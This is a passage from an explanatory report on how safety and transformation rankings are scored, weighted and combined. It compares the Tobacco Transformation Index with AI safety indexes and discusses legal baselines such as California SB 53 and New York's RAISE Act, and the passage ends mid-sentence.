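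Companies often lobby through trade associations, which makes their lobbying records harder to score. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, which he signed. A member company controls whether it belongs to the association and can object to its positions, but it may not have approved the veto request. A researcher could ask each member whether it agreed with the request and treat silence as some evidence that it did.

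Politicians' accounts are weaker evidence. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* reproduces the New York governor's announcement of the state's AI safety law, in which the sponsor, Alex Bores, claims to have defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to kill the bill. He doesn't name any companies there, so a ranking could not use his claim to deduct points from any of them.

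A publisher should also avoid treating all opposition to a law as misconduct. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the same trade association, argued that inconsistent state laws cost small businesses most. He cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. A company that opposes such a law may be right. Researchers have to read what a company asked for, including any alternative it proposed, before deciding whether its lobbying would have made people less safe.

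### AI developers' legal duties

Many practices were voluntary when AI rankings first scored them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to write safety frameworks, which are policies on what risks they test for and what they do when a danger threshold is reached. Less than two years later, California legally required large developers to publish one. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

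| Law | Status | Commonly scored practices that it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Technical documentation; for models with "systemic risk", also evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
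| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, regular assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Requirements similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| China's national rules | Several in force, others in draft | Security assessments before release, labels on AI-generated content, records of training data, refusal of some requests |

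The European dates come from the timetable in the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. It gives developers until August 2027 to make models comply if those models were on the market before the duties began, so the baseline can differ between two models from the same company. The Act is binding, and developers can also choose to sign the EU's separate Code of Practice to show how they will meet the Act's duties.

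The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the main requirements of the three American states' laws. According to the Future of Life Institute, the statutes require a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The institute's own indicators measure similar things. Publishing such summaries was voluntary in 2025, but a developer that does so in California in 2026 may only be complying with the law.

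Whether the law requires a safety practice can depend on a company's size as well as its location. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. All of them must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. California uses the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Publishing the same framework therefore goes beyond both laws for a developer with revenue of $400 million, but not for one with revenue above $500 million.

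A researcher also cannot determine the baseline just from where a company is based. The New York law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so a Chinese developer that offers a large enough model there could have New York duties as well as Chinese ones.

A single practice can be above one baseline and below another. Suppose a developer reports a serious incident ten days after establishing that it happened. That beats California's deadline by five days. If the incident happens in January 2027 and New York's law also applies, the developer has missed New York's deadline by a week. Margin scoring would need a rule for combining the two results. With annotated scoring, the researcher can report "ten days" and list both deadlines.

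### Which date counts?

New York's law shows how hard it can be to tell when a practice stopped being voluntary. According to Mondaq, the legislature passed a bill in June 2025, the governor signed it in December, and she signed the amended final version in March 2026. The duties begin in January 2027. A developer that published a framework in mid-2026 had no duty to New York yet but knew one was coming. It may have acted out of conviction, to prepare for the deadline, or because California already required it.

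The simplest rule is to count only laws in force on the evidence cut-off date. Under this rule, the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ranking would count California's law but not New York's or Illinois's. Some companies would get credit for preparing early for laws not yet in force, which seems harmless. Counting laws from the date they were signed would treat developers as bound by duties that nobody could yet enforce and that lawmakers might still change.

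Legal requirements can also be weakened. Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act in May 2026, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports this and a bill in Congress that could limit the states further. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one sponsor proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

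If Congress overrode a state's duties without replacing them, the practices they required would become voluntary again. Under margin scoring, every developer that kept up those practices would gain points without doing anything new, whereas practice scores would change only when a developer changed its conduct. A publisher that wants to compare editions over several years therefore has good reason to keep practice scores and record the date of each legal change beside them.

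New legal duties also make some indicators less useful. Once every large developer has to publish a safety framework, an indicator for having one will distinguish only the smallest developers and the lawbreakers from the rest. The index's publisher can keep the indicator as a compliance check and give more attention to what the frameworks contain. It will still have plenty to score. The Future of Life Institute found that published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. It also found that no developer had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm, for the flagship models in its 2026 ranking. The EU Code mentions such trials only as one possible method of evaluation.

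The same laws may give researchers better evidence. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, New York's new AI office will publish an annual summary of the incident reports it receives, including any from the public. If the summaries name companies, rankings could compare developers' disclosures with the incidents reported to the state. Some companies may not comply, since the fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large developer.

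### China's rules and recommendations

In China, the line between a legal duty and a voluntary practice is less clear. The Future of Life Institute describes a mix of binding national laws, local regulations, recommended standards, drafts and policy guidance. One recommended standard sets out how to assess the security of a generative AI service. It carries no penalties of its own, but regulators refer to it when they decide whether a company has met its binding duties, so a company that ignores it takes a legal risk. If an index aims to reward free choices, classing this standard as voluntary would give Chinese developers too much credit for following it.

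These rules cover only some of the conduct that AI safety rankings score. Chinese developers must label AI-generated content, for example, and the institute has an indicator on watermarking, which means marking AI output so that others can detect it. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers extreme risks from the most advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangers such as self-replication and helping users make biological weapons. Shenzhen already requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its regulation does not apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. So for most of the institute's indicators on dangerous capabilities, a Chinese developer that runs tests is doing more than national rules require, while a large developer in California is partly meeting a legal duty.

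### Is the AI Safety Index consistent?

The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers the relevant laws as context, including the two American state laws that had not yet taken effect. Its grading scales describe absolute standards of performance, with no thresholds based on those laws. This method is close to annotated scoring, except that the institute prints the laws in a long appendix rather than beside the grades.

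The published comments treat regulation unevenly. For Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the institute writes that the company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This could mean either that regulation raised their grades or that it explains why they have published so little. National regulation also cannot explain why DeepSeek scored only about half as much as the other two.

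The institute makes no similar comment about American developers, although it could have. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and California's law was already in force. Some of their frameworks predate that law and may go well beyond it. Even so, if readers need to know that regulation influenced a Chinese company's rating, they also need to know when it influenced an American company's.

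The institute correctly lists signing the EU Code under "voluntary cooperation", because a developer can comply with the AI Act without signing. But its description of the indicator refers to "voluntary compliance" with the Act's obligations, which are not voluntary. The indicator gives developers credit for complying by signing the Code, but not for meeting the same duties another way. If the institute scores the underlying practices elsewhere, as it does with model evaluations, the signature should carry little weight.

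Five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern this kind of voluntary cooperation: signing the EU Code, signing the Seoul pledge, signing a statement on superintelligence, reporting to the G7, and answering the institute's survey. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company has passed China's compulsory security assessment. The institute suggests that Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government regulates them in other ways. Its choice of indicators therefore favours companies from places where public pledges are common.

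Some of this can reasonably be defended. China's binding rules mostly concern matters other than catastrophic risk, so complying with them should earn little in a ranking focused on that risk, whichever scoring rule it uses. The reviewers also had grounds to call it "complete passivity" when a developer of very advanced AI leaves its whole strategy for extreme risks to the government. Nor does strict regulation guarantee a good grade. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which the institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation.

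The institute could remove most of the inconsistency without changing how its experts grade. For each practice in the evidence sheets, it could state which law, if any, required the company to follow that practice on the cut-off date. It could then tell reviewers to grade the practice itself and to use their written comments to discuss how much choice the company had.

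## How does conduct become points?

The *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* describes two ways to turn conduct into points. Researchers score a company's documents against a checklist, and they score its sales, spending and prices with a formula that compares the company with the others. TobaccoIntelligence reported that the index's team was changing its methodology before the second edition in 2022.

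### Promises, disclosures and results

The tobacco index's indicator on preventing youth access is a commitment indicator. A company earns points for having a policy with practical guidance, covering every type of product, setting out how it handles complaints, and training retailers. The next indicator, a transparency indicator, gives points for publishing breaches of that policy and for having an outside auditor check compliance regularly. One of the performance indicators is the price of a company's cheapest reduced-risk product divided by the price of its cheapest high-risk one, averaged across countries. A lower figure is better, because a high price for the reduced-risk product can stop smokers from switching to it.

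A company can do well on one type and badly on another. Halden Tobacco, the invented cigarette maker, might have an excellent youth policy, publish nothing about breaches of it, and charge twice as much for its e-liquids as for its cigarettes.

The labels are only a rough guide to what researchers look at. The tobacco index classes "Disclosure of Policy Positions" as performance, although researchers score it from documents. It classes its indicator on executives' bonuses as commitment, although one of the indicator's two metrics is about disclosing the bonuses.

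### Scoring with a checklist

As in Halden's earlier example, a company earns 2 points for each metric it meets on the tobacco checklist, or 1 point if it meets only half of a metric whose parts are joined by a capitalised AND. The researcher then divides the company's total by the maximum possible and multiplies the result by 5.

Suppose a researcher applies the four metrics on harm reduction strategy to Merrow Tobacco, an invented rival of Halden. Merrow acknowledges its role in tobacco deaths and formally commits to reducing them, which earns 2 points. It gets 2 more for a policy of phasing out cigarettes and offering alternatives, and 1 for a measurable target with no date. It explains the business risks of the change but barely mentions the opportunities, so the researcher decides it hasn't given the "comprehensive explanation" required by the remaining metric and gives it 0. Merrow's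 score is 5/8 × 5, or about 3.1.

The 0 is harsh, but the researcher can't award half the points because the lower-case "and" in that metric makes "risks" and "opportunities" a single requirement. A more generous researcher would have given 2 points, raising Merrow's score to 4.4. The designers tried to keep ambiguous language out of the metrics, but careful people can still disagree about what "comprehensive" means.

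How much a metric adds to an indicator's score also depends on how many metrics the indicator has. The indicator on marketing policy has six, so meeting half of one adds about 0.4 to its score. The indicator on disclosing discussions with stakeholders has only one, so meeting half of it adds 2.5.

Checklists are better at recording whether a practice exists than how good it is. Merrow would get the same 2 points for a target to cut cigarette sales by 1% by 2050 as for one to halve them by 2030. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same weakness in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores 12 AI developers for the nonprofit SaferAI. A developer gets credit for defining danger thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

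Their method measures detail more finely, with seven levels from 0% to 100% for each of 65 criteria. A framework gets 25% for addressing a criterion with limited information and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". The drawback is that scorers have to judge whether a framework meets the description for 25% or the one for 50%.

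*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) instead scored each of its 100 indicators 0 or 1. The team thought that binary scoring would be simpler and that narrow questions would overlap less. Asking more questions can recover some of the detail lost to binary scoring. The 2025 edition, for example, has 12 indicators on how developers acquire training data.

### Scoring sales and spending

The tobacco index's performance figures come in different units, such as cigarettes, dollars and percentages. The team puts them on one scale with *min-max normalisation*, which gives the worst company 0, the best 5, and the others a score according to how far they are between the two. If *x* is a company's figure, and *min* and *max* are the lowest and highest figures in the field, the formula for a positive indicator, where more is better, is

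score = 5 × (x − min) / (max − min)

For a negative indicator, where less is better, it is

score = 5 × [1 − (x − min) / (max − min)]

Suppose four companies have ratios of reduced-risk to high-risk sales of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. The table shows their scores under this formula and three alternatives.

| Ratio | Min-max | Min-max without the leader | Min-max on logarithms | Equal steps by rank |
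|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | – | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The company with a ratio of 0.10 scores only half a point more than the company with 0.02, though its ratio is five times as high. If the leader left the index, the 0.10 company's score would rise from 0.5 to 5.0 without any change in what it sells. While the leader stays, this indicator barely separates the other three companies, so their order depends mostly on other indicators.

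Logarithms and ranks spread the scores out, but they hide how far ahead the leader is. Three companies that sell at least ten cigarettes for every reduced-risk equivalent arguably deserve similar scores. Logarithms also don't work for a company with no reduced-risk sales, because zero has no logarithm.

An outlier can also raise other companies' scores. China National Tobacco sold about 2.31 trillion cigarettes in 2019 and Philip Morris International about 706 billion. If the negative formula were applied to cigarettes alone, and the lowest-selling company sold none, Philip Morris International would get 3.5 out of 5 for low sales despite being the second-largest seller. The real indicator includes other high-risk products and makes up only 1.4% of the total score, but it uses the same formula.

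Ratios can be hard to score when one of the figures is zero. The methodology gives a company with no reduced-risk products a score of zero, which is reasonable. It's harder to score a company that spent money over three years buying reduced-risk businesses but none buying high-risk ones, because its ratio would require dividing by zero. A company that made no acquisitions has a ratio of zero divided by zero, and it doesn't obviously belong at either end of the scale.

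### The assumptions inside a sales figure

To calculate a sales ratio, researchers first have to decide how many cigarettes a millilitre of e-liquid replaces. The tobacco team used 13. It had two estimates of the number of puffs in a millilitre, 60 from a Dutch public health institute and 231 from the claims of leading American brands. It took the midpoint, about 145, and divided by 11 puffs per cigarette. The Dutch estimate alone would have given 5 cigarettes and the brands' estimate 21, so a company's e-liquid sales could have counted for less than half as much or more than one and a half times as much.

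The team also adjusts sales for health risk. A literature review commissioned by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World rated products from 0 to 100, with cigarettes at 100 and chewing tobacco at about 11. To calculate the sales ratio, the team multiplies high-risk sales by the product's risk rating, and reduced-risk sales by 100 divided by the rating. Sales of a product rated 2 are therefore multiplied by 50, and sales of a product rated 1 by 100. Both products would be far safer than cigarettes, but a company selling the second would have twice the ratio. Small errors in the ratings of the safest products can therefore change the scores a lot.

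### Should companies be compared with each other or with a standard?

Min-max normalisation is a form of *relative scoring*, because each company's score depends on how the other companies perform. Under *absolute scoring*, researchers compare every company with a fixed standard, so all of them can pass or all can fail. The tobacco index uses both, although it is presented as a relative ranking. Its checklists are absolute, since every company could get full marks, but its relative formulas determine about 72% of the total score.

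The tobacco team admitted that an absolute ranking might better reflect companies' progress. It scored companies relative to one another because it couldn't identify ideal values for all the indicators, such as how fast high-risk sales ought to fall. It also thought that no company had made significant progress, and wanted to highlight the differences between companies to encourage competition.

The first reason is convincing for rates of change but less so for current sales. The index exists to help end cigarette sales, so a natural standard is for a company to sell only reduced-risk products. The four companies with ratios of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 have reduced-risk shares of about 2%, 5%, 9% and 44%. Multiplying those shares by 5 gives scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.2. The leader still scores far higher than the others, but readers can see that most of what it sells is high-risk.

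Under relative scoring, a company's score also depends on which other companies are included. A commentary in Tobacco Reporter (2024) called it "a total mismatch" to compare Gudang Garam, an Indonesian company, with British American Tobacco, which sold nearly eight times as many cigarettes in 2019. Under absolute scoring, adding or removing a company changes the others' ranks but not their scores.

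The min-max formula gives the best company full marks even when the whole field is poor, as scores for AI safety frameworks show. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against an absolute standard drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. The table converts five of the overall scores to a scale of 0 to 5, first directly and then with the min-max formula.

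| Developer | Published score | Absolute, out of 5 | Min-max, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1.70 | 5.00 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 1.65 | 4.81 |
| G42 | 24% | 1.20 | 3.08 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| Cohere | 8% | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Min-max scoring keeps the developers in the same order, but Anthropic goes from meeting about a third of the standard to a perfect score, and Cohere loses credit for the little it has. Anthropic could also keep its 5.00 without improving, provided nobody overtook it. If all 12 developers lost the same number of percentage points, no min-max score would change.

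Absolute scoring also has a problem, because somebody has to choose the standard. AI developers could object that the standard is unrealistic, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary developer that matched the best existing framework on every criterion. This ceiling was 54%, three times the median score. For risk governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them, the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. At least one developer has already written each commitment counted in the ceiling, which answers the objection that the standard is unrealistic.

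Absolute scoring is the better choice for a safety ranking wherever the publisher can defend a standard, because a regulator needs to know whether even the best company is good enough. Relative scoring may be enough for someone who only needs to choose between suppliers.

### Checklists and expert panels

The Future of Life Institute also grades on absolute standards, but it asks a panel of experts for letter grades instead of using a checklist. The experts can consider things that a checklist might leave out. In the 2026 safety frameworks domain, for example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, but reviewers raised their grades slightly because both had dedicated safety teams. Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks, so they could not have scored either company.

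A safety team may well protect the public more than a vague document does, so this flexibility is useful. But a reader who sees a D- for "Safety Frameworks" can't tell that the grade partly reflects something else. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts decide what matters and keeping their grades consistent.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between reviewers. The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American university scale, where a B+ is 3.3, a C+ is 2.3 and a D+ is 1.3. If one reviewer gives a company a B+ and another gives it a D+, the average is 2.3, the same as if both had given it a C+. Outsiders see only the average, so they can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed.

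Converting the average back into a letter requires another rule. OpenAI's overall score in 2026 was 2.28. The institute's results table gives OpenAI a C, which is correct if a C+ requires at least 2.3, but the text above the table gives it a C+, the grade nearest to 2.28. Using the nearest grade for every company would have raised Anthropic, which scored 2.66, from a C+ to a B-.

Letter grades and percentages can make similar evidence look very different. The institute's domain on safety frameworks uses indicators that SaferAI developed and evidence it supplied, but the institute's own panel does the grading. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. The two assessments covered different versions of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The rewrite probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the institute's reviewers criticised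 the new version for weakening earlier commitments. The panel probably used a lower standard.

The two methods also produced different rankings. The panel put Google DeepMind's framework ahead of Meta's, while SaferAI's scorers put Meta ahead by one percentage point. They marked Google DeepMind down for noncommittal wording and gave Meta credit for explaining how its models could cause harm.

### How often do scorers agree?

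The best published evidence comes from the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which two researchers scored every indicator independently. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports agreement on 85.2% of 1,000 scores in the first edition, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports agreement on 85.3% of 1,400 scores in the second.

Some of this agreement is luck, because two people who guess at yes-or-no questions will often give the same answer. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* the rate expected by chance, then

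κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In the first edition it was 0.67, so the researchers' agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. This value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the scores.

That is a good result, but it still left 148 disagreements, about 15 per company, which the researchers settled by discussion. Since each indicator is worth one point out of 100, two companies a few points apart could easily have swapped places if the discussions had gone differently. The test was also fairly easy, because the team had identified the information for each indicator before scoring began. It measured how consistently two people read the same evidence, but not whether they would find the same evidence or interpret it correctly.

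Other publishers provide less evidence of whether their scorers agree. At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion and two others reviewed the score. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure agreement, because the reviewers already knew the first score. However, SaferAI publishes a reason and supporting quotations for each of its 780 scores, so a critic can dispute any of them. The Future of Life Institute could publish the spread of its panel's grades without naming anyone, which would show readers which grades the panel disagreed on.

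### What does it mean when a company publishes nothing?

If researchers find no evidence of a practice, the company may lack it, keep it private, or have published it somewhere the researchers didn't look. The score is usually the same in all three cases.

A company can also lose points twice for not disclosing a practice. Suppose Halden pays its directors bonuses for moving smokers to safer products and none for selling cigarettes, but keeps its pay policy private. The tobacco index's indicator on incentives has one metric for having such bonuses and another for disclosing them. Halden deserves full marks on the first and nothing on the second, for a score of 2.5 out of 5. But researchers who rely on public documents can't see the bonuses, so Halden gets 0. The designers accept this effect, and the *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* warns that poor disclosure will probably lower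 the score for both transparency and the underlying practice.

There is a reasonable case for scoring silence as zero. If publishing a good practice earns points and has few drawbacks, most companies that have one will publish it, so silence suggests that a company has none. Readers also can't hold a company to a policy they haven't seen. The argument is weaker when publication has serious drawbacks, as when an AI developer would have to reveal how it protects its models from theft, or when a detailed promise could expose a company to legal action.

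The tobacco index treats missing spending figures differently, because researchers estimate them. A company can therefore gain by not disclosing what it spends on promoting cigarettes if the researchers' estimate would be too low, but it loses points if it keeps a good policy private.

Publishers could be more open about the uncertainty by reporting "not disclosed" separately from "no". If a company meets five of ten requirements, fails two and says nothing about three, its true score is between 50% and 80%. If the publisher reports only 50%, readers can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to missing information.

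### Ways to find out more

Publishers have several ways to fill these gaps, and each is suited to a different kind of missing evidence.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Practices that companies haven't published | Companies can refuse to answer or exaggerate |
| Company review of draft scores | Documents that researchers missed or misread | Companies have little reason to correct errors in their favour |
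| Site visits | Products and prices in shops | Visitors can't see decisions or internal records |
| Audit | Whether staff follow a policy | It is expensive and needs the company's cooperation |

Asking companies for information can change their scores considerably. For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers gathered public information, sent each developer its scores and the reasons for them, and gave it two weeks to object. For the second, they asked developers to submit reports on their own practices, then discussed the reports with them by email and video over several weeks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that the average score rose from 37 to 58.

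This rise is real progress in a transparency index, because the developers made the information public, but in an index of safety practices it might only mean that researchers had learned about things companies were already doing. The method also favours companies willing to do the work of reporting. Developers that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored higher than those whose reports the researchers prepared, though the first group may have been more open to begin with.

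Researchers can reduce that advantage by searching more thoroughly for information about companies that don't cooperate. Wan and colleagues found that using AI agents improved their search for information about developers, although people still had to check every item.

None of this establishes whether companies do what they say. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Outsiders could spot that broken promise because the model card should have been public, but they couldn't have spotted one about internal testing.

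Shop visits give the tobacco team independent evidence on prices and products, and AI researchers can also test any model that the public can use. Checking internal conduct requires an audit, which few publishers can afford or insist on. The tobacco index instead gives points to companies that hire outside auditors. On its indicator for breaches of marketing policy, a company gets full marks for an outside audit only if it also publishes a statement of how well it complied. Without that condition, a company could earn full marks for an audit that found serious failures and keep the findings to itself.

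## How are the points weighted and combined into a rank?

Once every indicator has a score, the publisher has to decide how much each one counts. A cigarette maker with excellent policies and rising cigarette sales could finish near the top of the ranking or near the bottom, depending on the weights.

### Comparing the categories in pairs

According to the *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology*, the team based its weights partly on asking the people it consulted how much each category should count. They agreed about some categories but not others. The team then also used the *analytic hierarchy process*, a technique that the mathematician Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. The technique compares items in pairs because people may find it easier to say whether marketing matters more than lobbying than whether marketing deserves 10% or 15%. For each pair, someone rates how much more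 important one item is than the other on a scale from 1 (equally important) through 3 (moderately more) and 5 (strongly more) to 9 (extremely more).

Six categories make 15 pairs. Each number in the team's published matrix shows how important the row's category is compared with the column's.

| | Strategy | Sales | Capital | Product offer | Marketing | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and management | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
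| Product sales | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Capital allocation | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Product offer | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Marketing | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Lobbying and advocacy | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

To turn the matrix into weights, a researcher divides each number by the total of its column, then averages the results across each row. The strategy column adds up to 7.83, so the 3.00 for sales becomes 3.00/7.83, or 38%. The other five columns give sales 40%, 52%, 33%, 38% and 33%. The average of all six, 39%, is the weight for sales.

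The next table compares the official weights with those in the team's May 2020 draft, *Tobacco Transformation Index – Preliminary Index Methodology*. The middle column comes from redoing the arithmetic on the printed matrix, not from the team.

| Category | Draft | Calculated from the matrix | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and management | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Product sales | 29% | 39% | 35% |
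| Capital allocation | 29% | 22% | 25% |
| Product offer | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| Marketing | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Lobbying and advocacy | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Supply chain (later dropped) | 7% | – | – |

Rounding the calculated weights to the nearest 5% gives sales 40% and capital allocation 20%, whereas their official weights are 35% and 25%. The other four match. The methodology calls the matrix an example, so the final comparisons may have been different. The views of the people consulted may also have changed the two weights.

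The printed matrix also breaks one of the method's rules. If one category is twice as important as another, the second must be half as important as the first, so the two numbers for any pair should multiply to 1. Three pairs, all involving strategy, fail this test. For example, strategy scores 0.50 against product offer, but product offer scores 1.00 against strategy, when it should score 2.00. Strategy's pairs with marketing and lobbying have similar errors. If the numbers in the strategy row are right, strategy's weight should be 9%. If those in the strategy column are right, it should be 14%. Neither correction explains the official weights for the two largest categories, because sales still come out at 37% or 38% and capital allocation at 20% or 21%.

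The method uses a *consistency ratio* to measure how much the judgements contradict each other. In the matrix, sales are three times as important as capital allocation, which is twice as important as marketing. Sales should therefore be six times as important as marketing, but the matrix has them at three times. Some contradictions are normal, and users of the method commonly accept a ratio of up to 0.1. With the three faulty pairs corrected in either direction, the tobacco matrix has a ratio below 0.04. The judgements are therefore fairly consistent, but they could still be wrong, because someone who consistently overrated lobbying would pass the same check.

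The tobacco team called the process "a more objective framework" than consultation. This overstates its objectivity, because the process only organises opinions that somebody still has to supply. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. That includes equal weights, which most indexes use. They express the opinion that every item matters equally, and they can hide that nobody knows how much each one matters.

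The handbook describes several other ways to set weights. In *budget allocation*, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. This works for up to about 10 or 12 indicators, so it would suit the tobacco index's six categories but not its 35 indicators. Statistical methods can derive weights from how indicators rise and fall together, but an indicator can vary closely with the others without being important. Another method, *benefit of the doubt*, gives each country or company the set of weights that favours it most. A company that still scored badly could hardly blame the weights, but readers would be comparing scores calculated with different weights.

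### How much is one indicator worth?

Few readers multiply the weights at each level, so they may not notice how much a single indicator counts. These are some of the tobacco index's effective weights, calculated from the published figures.

| Indicator | Category × subcategory × indicator | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of reduced-risk to high-risk products sold, by volume | 35% × 80% × 45% | 12.6% |
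| Ratio of research spending on reduced-risk and high-risk products | 25% × 100% × 32% | 8.0% |
| Disclosure of breaches of marketing law | 15% × 30% × 100% | 4.5% |
| Harm reduction strategy | 10% × 80% × 25% | 2.0% |
| Volume of high-risk products sold | 35% × 80% × 5% | 1.4% |

Four of the 35 indicators make up 41% of the score: the volume ratio, its change over three years, and the ratios for research and capital spending. Disclosure of legal breaches has the fifth-largest weight, more than three times that of the volume of high-risk products sold. Anyone who wanted to reduce smoking deaths would be unlikely to choose this order deliberately. It probably results from the structure of the index, because disclosure of breaches is the only indicator in its subcategory and so gets the subcategory's whole weight. If the designers had divided the marketing category's weight equally among its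 seven indicators, disclosure of breaches would be worth 2.1% of the score.

The handbook describes the opposite problem. When a publisher gives every indicator the same weight, a domain with many indicators counts for more than one with few, even if nobody intended it to.

The designers deliberately gave cigarette volume a low weight because they wanted to reward companies for moving smokers to safer products. Within the 35% for sales, the ratios and their rates of change account for 31.5 percentage points and high-risk sales alone for 3.5. If Halden Tobacco, the invented cigarette maker, goes from selling 100 billion cigarettes and the equivalent of 10 billion in reduced-risk products to selling 200 billion and 30 billion, its ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Halden then improves on the indicators with the most weight in the index, and the doubling of its cigarette sales counts directly against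 it only on indicators worth 3.5% in total.

In the more common case, cigarette volume counts for more than 1.4%. High-risk sales are also the denominator of the ratio, so a company that sells fewer cigarettes and the same amount of everything else improves on both measures.

This overlap is a form of *double counting*, in which two indicators measure largely the same thing and their weights add up. The tobacco index also scores sales by both value and volume, which will often move together. The handbook warns against removing an indicator because of correlation alone. In its example, an index of how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the two could still measure different steps in adopting the technology. In the tobacco index, volume is closer to harm, while value shows how much a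 company depends on cigarettes, so there is a reason to keep both if the designers choose their combined weight deliberately.

An effective weight also doesn't measure how much an indicator separates the companies. Suppose Halden scores 0.3 out of 5 on the volume ratio and its invented rival, Merrow Tobacco, scores 0.5, because one company far ahead has pushed everyone else's score towards zero. The difference adds only 0.025 to Merrow's total, despite the weight of 12.6%. If Halden publishes its breaches of marketing law and Merrow doesn't, their scores on that indicator could be 5 and 0. That difference would add 0.225 to Halden's total, nine times as much, even though the indicator has only about a third of the weight.

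The published weights also contain a small error. The two indicators for marketing expenditure are weighted at 20% and 60%, which leaves a fifth of their subcategory unassigned. This affects at most 0.45% of the total, but a company could not reproduce its score exactly without knowing how the team handled the gap.

Nobody can calculate effective weights for the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers each decide how to weight the indicators. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would be worth 4.2% of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing would be worth 1.7%. Another reviewer could base the whole information-sharing grade on two or three indicators. This discretion lets experts disregard trivial indicators, but it also means a company can't find out which improvement would raise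 its grade most.

### Can a strong domain make up for a weak one?

The tobacco index combines its scores with a *weighted arithmetic mean*. If *s* is a company's score in a category and *w* is that category's weight, then

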